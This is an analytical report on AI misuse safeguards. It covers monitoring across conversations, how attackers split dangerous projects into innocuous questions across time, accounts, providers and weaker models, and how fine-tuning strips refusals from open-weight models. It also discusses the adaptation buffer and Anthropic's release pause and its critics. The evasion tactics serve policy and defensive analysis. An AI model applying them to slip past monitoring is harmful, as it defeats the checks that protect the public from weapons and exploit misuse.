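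Monitoring across conversations can help because a combination of requests may be rare even when each request is common. For example, a service might have 10 million honest users, and a project might need five pieces of information. If 1% of those users ask for any given piece in a month, that is 100,000 people per piece. But if their interests are unrelated, the chance that an honest user asks for all five is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion, so an account that does would deserve a close look.

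Real interests are related, though. A microbiology student who asks for one piece may well need the others for the same course. If everyone who asks for a particular piece has a 50% chance of asking for each of the other four, then

10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5⁴ = 6,250

honest users ask for all five. That is far fewer than 100,000, but still too many to ban, and reviewing them all would take a lot of staff time. The provider needs other evidence, such as the person's employer or what they asked for in between.

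An attacker can also spread the questions out over time. Anthropic generally keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, so if someone asks one of the five questions every two months, the logs never contain two of them at once. Keeping data for longer would help, but it would reduce every user's privacy. An attacker with five accounts can ask one question from each. The provider then has to link the accounts, as Anthropic did in its investigations of model copying. If the accounts are with five different companies, no company sees more than one of the questions.

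Using a second model can have the same effect. Trajectory Labs produced working exploits by combining permitted material from Fable 5.1 with help from a weaker model. Anthropic could have read every conversation with its own model and still not have seen a complete exploit.

Decomposition helps experts more than novices, because the attacker has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. But a model without safeguards could do some of this planning, so decomposition will probably get easier as freely available models improve.

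### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of the controls that a hosted service has. Anyone who has the parameters can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. This takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power used to build the model. A separate safety filter works only if the person running the model leaves it on. The developer also has no accounts to ban or logs to review. In the simple model of exposure, the average time a bypass stays open becomes infinite, because releasing a safer version doesn't affect the copies people already have.

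A company that offers an open-weight model through its own website can still filter requests there. Running the largest models requires expensive hardware, but criminals can rent it. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Openness also has large benefits. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who can diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal because the model runs on their phones. Researchers can examine open-weight models in ways that closed developers rarely allow. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it.

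How much open-weight models limit the value of other safeguards depends on how far they lag behind closed models. In late 2025, AISI used other organisations' data to estimate the gap at four to eight months, and said it had narrowed over two years. More recent estimates vary with what they measure. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared the dates on which models reached the same scores. On 3 December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research organisation Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

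Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Trends fitted to a few models often break, but these give another reason to doubt that the gap will stay at its present size.

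Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model has been downloaded. Further training can undo a model's refusals fairly easily, but it can't bring out knowledge the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues call the technique promising and say it seems to work better against complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. Help with a weapon may depend on a lot of specialised knowledge, whereas a model can learn to be offensive from almost any large collection of text.

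Filtering training data also has limits. Bengio and colleagues point out that the datasets are so large that developers can hardly be sure of finding everything they want to remove. Someone might also give the model the missing documents later, or connect it to a search engine. Filtering looks much less useful in cybersecurity, because many of the skills needed to attack software also make a model good at writing it, and few developers would remove those skills.

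### The adaptation buffer

Since open-weight models eventually catch up, a control on the leading model can only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The adaptation buffer is the time between an ability's first appearance and the point when it becomes cheap and widely available. The control needs to hold only for that long, provided people use the time to make the ability less dangerous. In June, weaker models could already reproduce the published results of the Fable 5 bypass, so no buffer remained for those tasks.

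Suppose that six months from now, open-weight models will be able to find a certain kind of software flaw. The owners of exposed systems, working at a steady pace, need three months to repair them all. If the access control holds, they finish three months before open-weight models could be used to exploit those flaws.

Suppose someone finds a bypass and can use it from the end of the first week, when only about 8% of the systems have been repaired. If nobody closes the bypass, attackers have 12 weeks before the repairs are complete, and the closed model's six-month lead no longer matters.

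The damage depends on how many systems are still exposed while the bypass works. If all repairs take R weeks and the bypass is open from week a to week b, with b no later than R, the average system is exposed for

((R − a)² − (R − b)²) ÷ 2R

weeks. With R at 13 weeks, the formula gives these results.

| Bypass | Average exposure per system |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Opens at the end of week 1, never closed | 5.5 weeks |
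| Opens at the end of week 1, closed a week later | 0.9 weeks |
| Opens at the end of week 12, closed a week later | 0.04 weeks |

Closing the early bypass within a week removes 84% of the exposure. A bypass of the same length in the last week does one twenty-third as much damage. Safeguards therefore matter most just after release, when new models also attract the most testing and the most attempts to break them. The formula leaves out how quickly attackers act. If they can copy what they need from every exposed system in a day, closing the bypass within a week is too late.

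Three months for repairs may also be optimistic. The Linux fixes that researchers traced to Google's Pixel phones took a median of 181 days to arrive, which would use up the six months. If repairs do take three months, a lag of six or seven months leaves three or four months to spare, but a lag of 93 days leaves about two days. The owners must also know what to repair, so giving vetted defenders early access to a restricted model can help.

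Encryption is a current example. In early December, US security agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), pointed out that new AI abilities might have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. Urging the switch now is a good use of that lead, but the lead is a matter of months, and large organisations can take years to replace their encryption. New encryption also doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied.

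Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because no one can install a patch against a new disease. AISI found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Those models came out no later than October 2025. If open-weight models are also four to eight months behind in biology, they reached that level during 2026, unless their developers removed the relevant training data. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, but work on any protective measure that takes several years to build would have needed to start well before the ability appeared.

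### Slowing release

A company can also lengthen the buffer by delaying a model's release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters.

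*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A more capable model can do more harm through the same hole in a filter, so filters that were good enough for the last model may be inadequate for the next. Amodei also said that the company had restricted its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

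*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced both the pause on release and a separate decision to delay the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, until January. Some news reports conflated the two. The training delay is meant to improve alignment and make the model's parameters harder to steal, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The pause on release has no fixed length and depends on the filters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. That may help shorten the pause.

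Delaying a model avoids several of the problems that patches can't solve. Nobody outside the company can jailbreak a model they can't reach, split a project into harmless questions for it or copy its answers. But the benefit lasts only until a competitor releases a similar model. Amodei said that the top American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A pause by one company can therefore delay these problems by perhaps a few months. During that time, honest users go without a better model, including people who would have used it to repair software.

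Several critics think the company is doing too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction. But the group estimates from its modelling that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. It thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate doesn't cover the pause on release, which delays public access to a finished model by the full length of the pause.

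Amodei has also proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the shorter one by about two weeks, if companies kept to the wait throughout. He would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement, because he thinks making very powerful AI safe will take many years.

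Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". He objects that the company's attempt to set an example by staying in the lead also pushes its competitors to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but thinks the company's record supports the strategy.

Other critics suspect the company's motives. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that developers accuse Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects, and that critics wonder whether its safeguards also protect its business. That suspicion is more plausible for the hidden safeguards on Fable 5 than for a pause that gives up sales. Still, a company that holds back a model but keeps using it internally could gain an advantage over everyone else, so the limits on employees' use matter too.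 Investors didn't seem worried about lost sales. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though the essay may not have been the only reason for the rise.

Anthropic also decides for itself when the filters are good enough. When Amodei announced the pause, he didn't say what attack success rate or number of expert hours the filters must reach, so outsiders can't check whether the company ends the pause too early. He has proposed a defined procedure for the government to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but expects officials and companies to keep disagreeing about such decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough to settle them.
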